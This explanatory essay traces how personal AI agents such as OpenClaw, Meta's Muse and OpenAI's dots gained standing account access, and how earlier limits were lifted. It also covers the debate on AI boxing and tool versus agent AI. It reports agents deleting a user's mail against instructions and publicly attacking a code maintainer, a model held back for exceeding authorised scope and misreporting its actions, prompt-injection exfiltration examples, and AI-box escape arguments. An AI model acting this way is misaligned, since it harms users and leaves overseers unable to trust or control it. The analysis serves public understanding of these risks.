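The programmer Peter Steinberger started a much more successful agent on 25 November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and finally OpenClaw. Like Auto-GPT, it was a free scaffold that relied on somebody else's model. It generally ran on the user's own computer, and the user gave it instructions through an ordinary messaging app.

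Willison's *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”* (2026), a page of the developer's blog, reproduces a list of tools that OpenClaw generated at Willison's request. The agent could read, write and edit files, run shell commands, manage background programs, search the web, fetch pages and control a browser. Its control panel also had a page for scheduled jobs. Coding agents could already use files and a shell, but people also left OpenClaw running all day, connected it to their email and messages, and let it start work on a timer.

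The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought these agents, which he called "claws", were a new layer of software. Agents had added tools and a loop to language models, and claws added scheduling and persistence to agents. Willison expected the word to stick as a name for the whole category.

OpenClaw had 114,000 stars on GitHub by the end of January 2026 and 196,000 by 15 February. By then, about 600 people had contributed to its code. Karpathy bought a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to experiment with claws, and a shop assistant said the machines were selling fast. Shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes even smaller computers, rose by as much as 42% in a day. Some newspapers credited OpenClaw, though Raspberry Pi's chief executive had also just bought shares. OpenClaw still required some technical skill to install, and Willison saw its popularity despite this as a sign that people really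 wanted such an assistant.

AI companies noticed as well. In mid-February Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI and a plan to hand OpenClaw over to an independent foundation.

### What went wrong with OpenClaw

One user, Summer Yue, asked OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of context and had to replace the earlier conversation with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The summary left out the instruction to wait. OpenClaw started deleting mail in bulk and carried on while Yue typed "STOP OPENCLAW" on a phone. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

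Yue had set up an approval step, but only as a sentence in the model's context. Auto-GPT's approval step in 2023 was cruder but safer, because ordinary software waited for the user to type "y", so the step didn't depend on an instruction staying in the model's context.

A second incident harmed someone who had never installed the program. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 Shambaugh rejected a code change from an account that appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent. The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology, but kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about them. Some readers doubted that the agent had acted alone, and Willison agreed that a person could easily have prompted it to write the post. The anonymous operator eventually contacted Shambaugh.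 Whether or not the agent had acted alone, neither the maker of the model nor the maker of the scaffold could answer for what had happened.

OpenClaw also had ordinary software flaws, including one that let an attacker take over a user's copy if the user clicked a malicious link. Its developers fixed that flaw at the end of January. Criminals also uploaded malware to its public library of skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks.

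Prompt injection is harder to fix. OpenClaw could read strangers' messages, see private files and send data out, and an attacker who wants to steal a document needs all three abilities. Removing any one of them would make the agent much less useful to both the attacker and its owner.

Cautious users ran OpenClaw in isolation. Willison used a container, a kind of sandbox. Karpathy was uneasy about OpenClaw but liked NanoClaw, an alternative that uses containers by default and has only about 4,000 lines of code at its core. A container protects the files on the computer, but it would not have saved Yue's email, because the agent's permission to delete messages from the account was all it needed.

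### Muse

Meta released its personal agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and most of its uses were free. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse*, 2026), Muse could work in the background to cancel unused streaming subscriptions, look for discounts, and phone an insurance company to negotiate the price. Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store within two weeks.

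ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (2026), a summary of a newsletter, reports an outside estimate that Muse had 642,000 daily users on American phones after 12 days, about three times as many as ChatGPT's mobile app had at the same point after its launch. Meta could advertise Muse to an enormous existing audience. Still, Muse's users only had to open an app and enter a payment card, whereas OpenClaw's had needed to set up a machine.

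Each Muse agent works on its own isolated computer in Meta's data centres, so a mistake can't damage files on the user's laptop. Before Muse does something consequential, Meta shows the user an approval card outside the chat, presumably to stop a hijacked model from imitating the card or persuading the user to bypass it. Meta also removes sensitive information from email before the model reads it, which limits what a prompt injection could steal. OpenClaw users would have had to build these protections themselves.

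TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that Muse had given a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger to come over. A user might well want an agent to handle routine messages to buyers, but here the harm came from what the message said. An approval step helps with that only if it covers ordinary messages and the user reads them.

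Meta had also run an internal experiment in which human contractors handled some of Muse's phone calls. One contractor made a racist remark during a call, and Meta ended the experiment after employees objected on privacy grounds.

### Dots

OpenAI announced its own version, called dots, on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quoted Altman describing it as "an AI helper that always has your back". The user gives a dot a goal and connects the apps it needs. The dot then keeps working between conversations on a cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to watch.

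Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reported that dots could connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. ChatGPT's first plugins, in March 2023, came from twelve companies. A dot has a cloud computer, but with permission it can also work directly on its owner's laptop, where it may reach personal files.

Users decide what their dot may do alone. ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps illustrate the choices. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Always ask", under which ChatGPT needs approval even to read from an app, and "Allow read actions", under which it needs approval only for changes. The default for plugins is looser than either and allows all "low-risk actions". In September OpenAI extended this default to new connections to medical and fitness records. It explained in its release notes that more than 70% of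 people using those connections had already stopped ChatGPT from asking each time it used the data.

OpenAI fixed some other rules itself:

- When nobody has given it a task, a dot looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research it has read-only access. It can't send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser.
- Actions that could affect an account or share information go through auto-review, the automatic check that OpenAI also uses in Codex.
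- Purchases need the user's approval, and users have to change passwords themselves.
- A separate monitoring system can pause or stop a dot.

The read-only rule is a sensible safeguard for unprompted work. An agent that reads email unprompted will sometimes read a malicious message when nobody is watching, and under this rule it can't act on the message at that moment. It could still suggest something harmful later, and the user might agree to it. Removing the browser also closes the leak through web addresses that remained in ChatGPT's first browser.

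From 28 October some American subscribers could text their dot, and it could text them first. Nobody else can text it, so strangers can't reach the model that way. On 13 November OpenAI began to introduce a wallet for purchases, also in the United States. The user sees the seller, the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The dot then pays with a substitute card number and never receives the real one. People buy things much less often than coding agents run commands, so approval fatigue should be a smaller problem here.

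In the best-known success from early testing, a dot noticed that its tester had forgotten to bill a publication for some work, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. Inside OpenAI, dots start investigating when somebody reports a bug in the company's chat, and they turn new designs into working apps. These examples come from OpenAI, which had reason to choose good ones, and they don't show how often dots get things wrong. The company told users to review important work because dots "can still make mistakes".

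### From the $100 plan to the $20 plan

At launch, OpenAI offered dots to subscribers on its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, and to businesses on its Business Premium plan. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom did not yet have access. On 2 December 2026, nine weeks after launch, OpenAI extended dots to those countries and to the $20 Plus plan.

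The delay was mainly due to cost. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, recalls that Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had called dots "compute-heavy" a month earlier and said a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then began sending some tasks to cheaper models. According to OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, such as booking a class or ordering groceries. OpenAI said it had also used the time to make dots more reliable with help from Pro subscribers. Free users had waited for a better version of ChatGPT's memory for a similar reason.

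By the standard used for the other grants, personal agents that start work unprompted and act through a person's accounts became generally available in September 2026, at first only in some countries. Simpler forms existed earlier. For example, OpenAI's Codex app could run scheduled tasks in February 2026, as long as the user's laptop was on.

*OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic released an agent called Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October, so three large companies had entered the market in about six weeks. SpaceX already had an agent called Grok Bot. The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* described OpenAI, which had pioneered agents that take over a browser, as responding to its rivals.

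### The model that OpenAI held back

The day before it launched dots, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped plans to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. According to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, it failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken.

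Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because a persistent agent that can't open a file will look for another way to access it. Whether that is resourceful or unauthorised depends on why the agent couldn't open the file.

Both failures would be especially serious in an agent with standing access. People who leave an agent alone with their accounts rely on it to respect the limits they set, and they learn what it did mostly from its own reports. OpenAI therefore had good reason to keep this model out of dots, which it launched on the existing GPT-6 Astra.

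The tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra, but because they only compared the two models, they could not show that GPT-6 Astra was good enough to be left alone with someone's email. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with extra monitoring for cases where an agent might have misread its instructions. The timing was also uncomfortable, because OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

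A company can decide separately which models to release and what tools and access to give them. In July 2023 OpenAI withdrew browsing from ChatGPT but left the model in place. In September 2026 it cancelled a model's release and, a day later, gave an older model more access than ChatGPT had ever had. The cancelled release therefore did not show that OpenAI was becoming slower to grant access.

Access to an account can also outlast the model that first used it. A user connects an email account to a dot, and OpenAI chooses which model runs the dot. By December, some tasks were running on models that did not exist when the first users connected their accounts. Those users had in effect given access to any model OpenAI chose, so its decisions about which models to hold back matter more once millions of accounts are connected.

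### How much a lab could have prevented

Meta and OpenAI control nearly everything about Muse and dots. They run the model, the scaffold and the cloud computer, and they could switch off any connection for every user in a day, so for these products the developer decides what the model may do. But no single company can keep agents with standing account access off the market. If OpenAI had never launched dots, Americans could still have used Muse.

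OpenAI had much less control over Auto-GPT, but it had some. In March 2023 no other widely available model was as good as GPT-4, and every step of Auto-GPT's cycle passed through OpenAI's servers. The company could have closed the accounts of people who ran it, or searched incoming prompts for Richards's distinctive wording. Users would have reworded the prompts, and a stricter filter would have caught paying customers whose programs also sent the model a list of commands. OpenAI instead made such programs easier to write by introducing function calling.

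By 2026 even a determined lab could have done little to stop OpenClaw. If the lab cancelled users' accounts, they could switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and which can't be recalled once downloaded. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released an open-weight model called Kimi K2.5 the same week OpenClaw became famous, and advertised it for use in agents. The strongest models were still closed, so the leading labs acting together could have made OpenClaw work less well. To do that, they would have had to distinguish its requests from those of the coding agents they were selling, which also need access to files and a shell.

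The labs had more influence over capability. Auto-GPT had most of the important affordances in 2023 but was nearly useless, whereas OpenClaw had a similar set in 2026 and could empty an inbox. Better scaffolds explain some of the difference, but much of it must come from models that the labs had trained to call tools reliably over many steps. The labs did this training for their own products, but it also improved everybody else's scaffolds. To keep its models away from people's accounts, a lab would have had to give up that training, and therefore its coding business.

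Training can also make a model safer in any scaffold. A model that has learned to check before deleting things, or to ignore instructions in a stranger's email, will tend to do so in OpenClaw as well as in the lab's own app. Training therefore gives the lab some influence over how the model behaves once it has access to a person's accounts, though it doesn't let the lab decide whether the model gets that access.

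How soon agents get standing access depends partly on how many people can decide to grant it. A company weighs lawsuits, its reputation and the cost of computing before it offers standing access to millions of customers. When any programmer can write the scaffold and any user can connect an account, the least worried person grants it first. A forecast that somebody would leave a language model running with a browser, a shell and no approval step came true in the spring of 2023, but a forecast about companies' products would not have come true until September 2026.

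Website owners can also try to keep agents out. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly, and is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Muse is fairly easy to block because it runs in Meta's data centres. An agent that uses its owner's browser and home connection looks much more like a customer.

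## How long the restrictions set at launch lasted

Each lab decided what its own products could do at launch and when to relax those restrictions, though no single lab could keep agents like OpenClaw off the market. In March 2023 OpenAI put strict limits on ChatGPT's first browser and first code sandbox, and it took about two years to offer products without those limits.

### Five affordances on one timeline

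The table gives the number of months from the start of each launch restriction to the first mainstream product that dropped it. The prototypes are well-known early examples, though not always the earliest. The date for MemGPT, a research system that moved information between a model's context and outside storage, comes from *Field Timeline*, a chronology of research on language-model agents.

| Affordance | Research prototype | First limited release | General release | Launch limit | Limit lifted | Months |
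| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Reading the web | Dec 2021 (WebGPT) | Feb 2023 (Bing Chat) | May 2023 (Bing Chat, ChatGPT) | ChatGPT's browser can only fetch pages (Mar 2023) | Jan 2025 (Operator) | 22 |
| Running code | – | Mar 2023 (code interpreter) | Jul 2023 | Code has no internet access (Mar 2023) | Jun 2025 (Codex, as an option) | 26 |
| Persistent memory | Oct 2023 (MemGPT) | Feb 2024 (ChatGPT) | Apr 2024 | Only saved notes carry over (Feb 2024) | Apr 2025 (ChatGPT) | 14 |
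| Computer use | Sep 2022 (ACT-1) | Oct 2024 (Claude, for developers) | Jul 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | Operator works only in a remote browser (Jan 2025) | Oct 2025 (Atlas) | 9 |
| Standing account access | Mar 2023 (Auto-GPT) | Nov 2025 (OpenClaw) | Sep 2026 (Muse, dots) | Dots can only read during unprompted research (Sep 2026) | Still in force | 2 so far |

Browsing, code execution and memory each took about three months to get from a first limited release to general release. Computer use and standing account access each took about nine. Companies may be slower to release more consequential features, but five cases are too few to establish that. The comparison is also loose for standing account access, because OpenClaw was one programmer's free software and Muse was Meta's product.

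In the last column, more recent launch limits seem to have lasted less time, partly because of when they began. A limit that began in January 2025 can't yet have lasted 26 months, so any recent limits that turn out to be long-lived have no final figure yet. The limits also had different purposes. OpenAI restricted the browser and the sandbox for safety, whereas it limited ChatGPT's memory to a short list of notes at least partly because that was the simplest way to build it.

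### From fetching pages to placing orders

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first browser on 23 March 2023, it did not let the browser submit forms, because such "transactional" operations had more "surface area" for security and safety problems. Twenty-two months later, on 23 January 2025, it released Operator, which users could tell to fill out forms, order products and make reservations, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025).

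The 22-month interval applies only to OpenAI and the open web. ChatGPT could already act on partner companies' services through plugins on the day the browser launched. In October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, which let developers build agents that filled in forms on any website. Measured to that release, the interval is 19 months.

By January 2025, OpenAI had replaced the ban with conditions, chiefly that Operator should ask before submitting an order, but it had not solved the safety problem. The new rule was weaker in one respect, because it relied on the model's training. The 2023 browser's software allowed only GET requests, so it could not submit a form whatever the model wrote. In tests, Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, sometimes failed to ask for approval, though it always asked before financial transactions.

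### From a sealed sandbox to optional internet access

When OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025, more than two years after the code interpreter, it set much the same restriction. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent worked in an isolated container, could use only the customer's code and preinstalled packages, and had no internet access during a task. On 3 June OpenAI let users turn on internet access. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Codex could then install and upgrade packages and run tests that needed outside resources.

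OpenAI's coding products as a whole took a little over 26 months to go from a sandbox with no internet access to optional access, but in the cloud version of Codex that restriction lasted 18 days.

Codex's launch restriction on internet access ended only for users who changed a setting. Sam Altman warned in his announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced in *Codex agent internet access*, that access was "off by default and there are complex tradeoffs". It was still off by default in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, customers who want to allow only certain sites can start from a ready-made list of those that programmers commonly use for packages. They can also allow only GET and two other types of request that don't normally change anything on a website. OpenAI had imposed a similar restriction on all users of ChatGPT's browser in 2023, but made it optional in Codex.

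In OpenAI's example of the danger, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The bug report contains a command that sends the description of the project's latest change to an attacker's server, and Codex runs it. Either the GET setting or the ready-made list would stop the command, because it sends a POST request to a server that isn't on the list. Neither precaution is complete, since GET requests can leak private text too.

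The 26-month figure could be slightly too high. In April 2025 OpenAI had released a version of Codex that ran on the user's own machine. In its most automatic mode, according to OpenAI's early instructions, every command ran with the network disabled. The other modes asked before running shell commands, and on Linux there was no sandbox by default. A Linux user could therefore presumably let a command go online by approving it, which would shorten the interval to about 25 months.

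The interval is much longer for the original product. Code in ordinary ChatGPT conversations still had no general internet access at the end of August 2026, 41 months after the code interpreter's launch. OpenAI kept this limit and offered internet access in new products, where programmers were the people most likely to want it. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that ChatGPT's code sandbox would go three years without general internet access was right, but would have been badly wrong to expect the same across OpenAI's products.

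Later limits on code and memory did not last as long. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, had a terminal that could fetch only images and certain datasets. Almost exactly a year later, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, whose cloud version could contact outside services. OpenAI had also turned off memory in ChatGPT agent, but by late October 2026 it was describing dots as agents with both memory and plugins, so it had kept the two separate for at most 15 months.

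### Counting from general release

The figures so far compare the first releases of each product, even when few people could use them. Counting from general release to general release changes both of the main intervals:

| Interval | First release to first release | General release to general release |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| From a browser that only fetches pages to one that submits forms | 22 months | 26 months |
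| From a code sandbox without internet to one with optional access | 26 months | 23 months |

The interval for forms becomes longer because OpenAI restricted Operator to American subscribers paying $200 a month. Subscribers to the $20 plan got a similar browser with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland got it later. The interval for code becomes shorter because the code interpreter did not reach all subscribers until July 2023, while Codex reached the $20 plan the day it gained internet access.

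Either way, the two limits lasted about two years on average. Mixing limited and general releases makes more difference. For the browser, the interval is 20 months from general release to Operator's limited release, but almost 28 months from the first limited release to the general release of ChatGPT agent. Someone arguing that OpenAI was hasty or patient could therefore shift the figure by eight months using only correct dates.

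The more recent limits also look shorter by this measure. ChatGPT's memory was limited to saved notes for 11 months counting from its general release, or 14 counting from the first test. ChatGPT agent gave subscribers an agent that worked in a remote browser, and only three months later they could use one in their own browser, though at first they needed a Mac.

### Limits that remain, and limits that returned

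OpenAI's agents still need the user's approval to buy things. Operator was meant to ask before submitting an order in January 2025, and dots needed approval in November 2026. By then the rule had lasted about 22 months, as long as the earlier ban on submitting forms, which it replaced, and there was no sign that OpenAI planned to drop it.

OpenAI kept the requirement for user approval even as it relaxed the rules around it. Since 25 August 2026, subscribers have been able to sign in to a website through ChatGPT Work's cloud browser and let the agent work there. OpenAI suggests using it to fill out passport renewal forms or check the cost of an X-ray on an insurer's website. The agent still has to ask before it completes a payment or reservation, and users still enter their own passwords, which the model never receives. On Macs, ChatGPT can send messages through Apple's Messages app, but by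 default the user approves both the text and the recipients.

The approval rule has probably lasted because it causes OpenAI and its customers little trouble. A confirmation delays a purchase by a few seconds, and most people would want to see the price anyway. Blocking the internet, by contrast, stopped programmers from doing routine work, which gave them a reason to want the block removed.

OpenAI has been just as cautious about moving money. Operator declined bank transactions, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse transfers. American users can now connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT, and those on the free plan have been able to since October 2026. But OpenAI describes the feature as a way to understand spending and investments, and does not mention payments or transfers.

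A few restrictions have come back after OpenAI lifted them. The clearest case is ChatGPT's browser, which OpenAI withdrew for twelve weeks in 2023 over a paywall flaw. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* (2023), OpenAI said such problems were "why we started with a beta". ChatGPT's code sandbox could install packages in January 2026 but seemed to have lost that ability by August. OpenAI had never announced the feature, so it may have been a trial.

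### The AI Agent Index

Most of these dates come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two editions of a survey cover more of the market. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, documented 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. About half had first come out in the second half of that year. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues chose fewer systems and studied them more closely. An agent had to meet three sets of criteria by 31 December 2025:

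- Agency (all required): it could do most of a task on its own, make at least three tool calls without help, change things on a computer, and handle loosely worded or unfamiliar requests.
- Impact (at least one required): it attracted at least 10,000 web searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars if it was open source; its developer was worth at least $1 billion; or its developer appeared on one of several lists of leading AI companies.
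- Practicality (all required): it was publicly available, general-purpose, and usable without software engineering skills.

Thirty systems qualified: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Twenty-four of them came out or received major agentic updates in 2024 and 2025. This fits the timeline, but the survey exaggerates the surge because it includes only products that were available and prominent at the end of 2025. It leaves out older products that had failed or closed, such as ChatGPT's original plugins.

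The 2025 edition also reports that six of the business platforms could run agents that started when an email arrived or a database changed, with nobody involved while they worked. Companies could therefore buy agents with standing access at least eight months before Meta released Muse to consumers.

Approval steps varied by type of product. Terminal agents asked before editing files or running commands. Browser agents generally asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. On HubSpot's business platform, agents needed approval by default, but customers could remove that requirement for agents that started automatically.

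For most products, outsiders can't tell how well such limits work. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. The share missing was highest for business platforms, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%. Only ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had public safety evaluations of the agent itself. Many launch limits are part of the scaffold, so testing the model alone doesn't show whether they work.

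Developers had disclosed results from their own safety tests for five of the 30 agents, compared with five of the 67 systems in the previous edition. The share may have risen partly because the new criteria favoured large companies, which tend to publish more.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not run experiments on the agents. An empty item means they found no information, so a company may have done tests it never published. They searched in English and Chinese and could have missed documents in other languages. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

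Documents can also conflict. Staufer and colleagues describe Perplexity's browser Comet as carrying out requests without approval steps, whereas Perplexity has said Comet must ask before sending an email or making a purchase. Testing Comet would show which account was right on that day, but not when the rule began. Their survey records agents at a single date, so it can't show how long other restrictions lasted. It was also soon out of date, since OpenClaw became famous only weeks after the cutoff.

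## The argument that a careful builder would keep AI in a box

In March 2023, OpenAI put ChatGPT in a loose box, with a sandbox that had no internet connection and a browser that could only fetch pages. About two years later, it was selling products without those limits. Theorists had been arguing since at least 1993 about much stricter boxes, usually for an AI far more intelligent than any person.

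Critics of boxing often conflated two predictions. The first was that boxing would fail, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would break out or talk somebody into releasing it. The second was that boxing would go unused, because the people who built AI would want to connect it to other systems. Someone who made only the first prediction could still have expected every laboratory to try boxing first, and the release of Bing Chat and plugins would have proved them wrong.

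### Virtual worlds and oracles

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who believed people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge thought boxing would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a narrow data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoners is then about half a minute for the masters. Given a few years, the prisoners could surely give helpful advice that also happened to set them free.

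The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more elaborate box. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about one of his talks, describes a plan to create AI inside simulated worlds that people would build and monitor. One rule was "no red pills", after the pill that lets a character leave the simulation in *The Matrix*.

In a paper the next year, Chalmers conceded that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. People would have to observe the AI to get any use from it, and observing it lets information out. Containing it would also require stopping information from getting in, because an AI that could read human texts could work out much of human psychology, and then what to say to get released. Chalmers wrote of an AI far beyond human intelligence that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

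Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems. If these systems behaved well, people could allow limited communication and later connect them to the physical world. Developers broke Chalmers's rules before they gave large language models any tools, by training the models on human text and selling them for conversation.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined a less isolated design called an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found their survey of control methods discouraging, because physical barriers were always worth using but not enough, and the other methods were inadequate or dangerous. They still considered an oracle easier to make safe than an AI that could act freely, and thought researchers should explore the design.

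Work on oracles continued for years. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warned that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. All of these authors focused on what a builder should do and said much less about whether builders would do it.

### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, tried to show by experiment that boxing would fail. In games that Chalmers's paper dates to 2002, Yudkowsky took the role of a boxed AI in a private text chat and another person took the role of the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could win simply by refusing to open the box. Yudkowsky won the first two games and insisted on keeping the conversations secret.

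Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow researcher, recall one of the bets in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The gatekeeper staked $20 with nothing to win, and lost. Yudkowsky says he used no trick, such as offering the gatekeeper $21 to give in.

The games are weak evidence because they show only that one person could persuade another to say yes when little was at stake, and nobody else can read how it happened. On LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this debate took place, one reader objected that a real gatekeeper would have far stronger reasons to refuse. Another replied that a real AI could also offer far more in return for its release. Neither point helps settle whether a company would put an AI in a box at all.

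### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that differ in their last step. Both use data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool reports that action to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the last step, they can always have the program report the action instead of taking it. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software, and thought people should picture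 advanced AI as a tool by default.

Karnofsky's tool has no wants, so it does not need a box, which is meant to contain an AI that might want to get out. Karnofsky had already discussed the idea with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, in a conversation they published as a transcript (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011).

Karnofsky also considered a tool that needed more data. It could recommend what to collect, or collect it through a fixed set of safe, simple actions, such as sending queries to Google. People could later let it skip human review of some steps, once experience had shown that those steps worked. This fairly closely matches how OpenAI began giving models tools, with search queries and page fetching, and how approval steps later loosened. But Karnofsky was describing a cautious way to develop a tool, while companies followed a similar route towards selling agents.

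Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun their rivals. He replied that, by conventional wisdom, it was extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before being very sure that it would help rather than harm. A programmer who did so, he argued, would be ignoring that wisdom out of "shortsighted greed" and would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theories either. He therefore favored security measures to prevent the launch of unsafe agents.

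Readers were quick to doubt that tools would stay tools. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described usually writing a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator considered this progression from question-answerer to tool to agent natural, but said it had taken many errors to learn how to stop the agents from making a mess. Another reader compared using a tool to looking up a route to the airport, and using an agent to getting into a taxi and asking to go there. The reader argued that somebody would build the agent because people would find it more useful.

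*Tools want to become agents*, another LessWrong post, makes a more theoretical argument. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the work. The tool can recommend this without wanting anything, but the owner still has to accept the plan.

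### Gwern's argument that agents would win

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave the fullest reply in 2016. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would beat tools both in the market and in intelligence. The market argument has four premises:

1. *People want results, and advice is only a substitute.* Someone who asks Google Maps for a route really wants to arrive without having to drive.
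2. *A person who must approve each step limits the speed of the whole process.* If that person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster, the process runs 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times as fast. However large *s* becomes, this can't exceed 1/*h*. A trading program whose human overseer takes up half the time can never do better than double its speed.
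3. *As AI improves, the person's checks become less useful and can do harm.* In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human players' own mistakes, including slips of the mouse, were increasingly deciding games.
4. *Somebody will remove the person, and competition will punish those who don't.* People differ in how much risk they accept, so some will choose agents whatever the others do.

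Gwern concluded that people would prefer agents unless they were considerably worse than tools. Regulation, fear of rare disasters or the risk of someone hacking a whole fleet of machines could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but there would always be pressure to adopt them.

The argument about intelligence adds two more premises:

5. *An agent can do anything a tool can.* It can decline to act and simply report. In mathematical terms, the best choice from a larger set is never worse than the best choice from a smaller set inside it. Gwern noted that a real agent would need enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to recoup the cost of exploring.
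6. *Being able to act makes a system better at thinking.* It can choose which parts of a problem to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, and when to consult outside software or the internet.

Gwern supports the sixth premise with a known result about learning from chosen examples. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a thousand examples if they are picked at random, but only about ten if it can choose each one, because it can then halve the remaining interval every time. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a Go program that began by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

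Events since 2023 fit the market argument well. Anthropic's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than Claude Code's human testers did, much as we would expect from the third premise. The second premise helps explain why OpenAI kept the approval step for purchases but let programmers lift the block on internet access.

The argument about intelligence applies less to tools and accounts. Most of the choices Gwern lists take place inside a computation or during training, and a developer can allow those on a machine with no outside connection. AlphaGo, for example, could play against itself without outside access. Only the choices to use outside software, databases or the internet involve affordances in the sense used here.

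The large language model GPT-3 also complicated the argument, because it got most of its ability from predicting fixed text, which is how Gwern's tools learn. A later critic of the essay argued that AIs would continue to get most of their intelligence from training on static data, but conceded that agents would be useful and that people would build them. A defender of Gwern's view replied that text written by people is full of plans and actions, so a model trained on it learns to imitate agents. As the defender remembered it, someone had connected GPT-3 to a command line and tried to make it autonomous as early as June 2020, within weeks of getting access.

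Gwern also lists an opposing work, *Reframing Superintelligence* by Drexler (2019), whom Vinge had criticised. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expected AI built for narrow tasks to win economically despite the advantages of agency. General-purpose agents such as Muse and dots are evidence against that forecast so far.

### Who said that boxing would go unused

The prediction is at least six years older than Gwern's essay. When Chalmers's paper came out in 2010, a LessWrong commenter called its ideas about isolation unrealistic, arguing that people wanted machine intelligence to help them reach their goals and that it couldn't do that from inside a virtual world. The commenter expected test environments, but said that "of course" nobody would keep such machines permanently restrained. The systems administrator and the people who warned Karnofsky about a race for power were making similar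 points by 2012.

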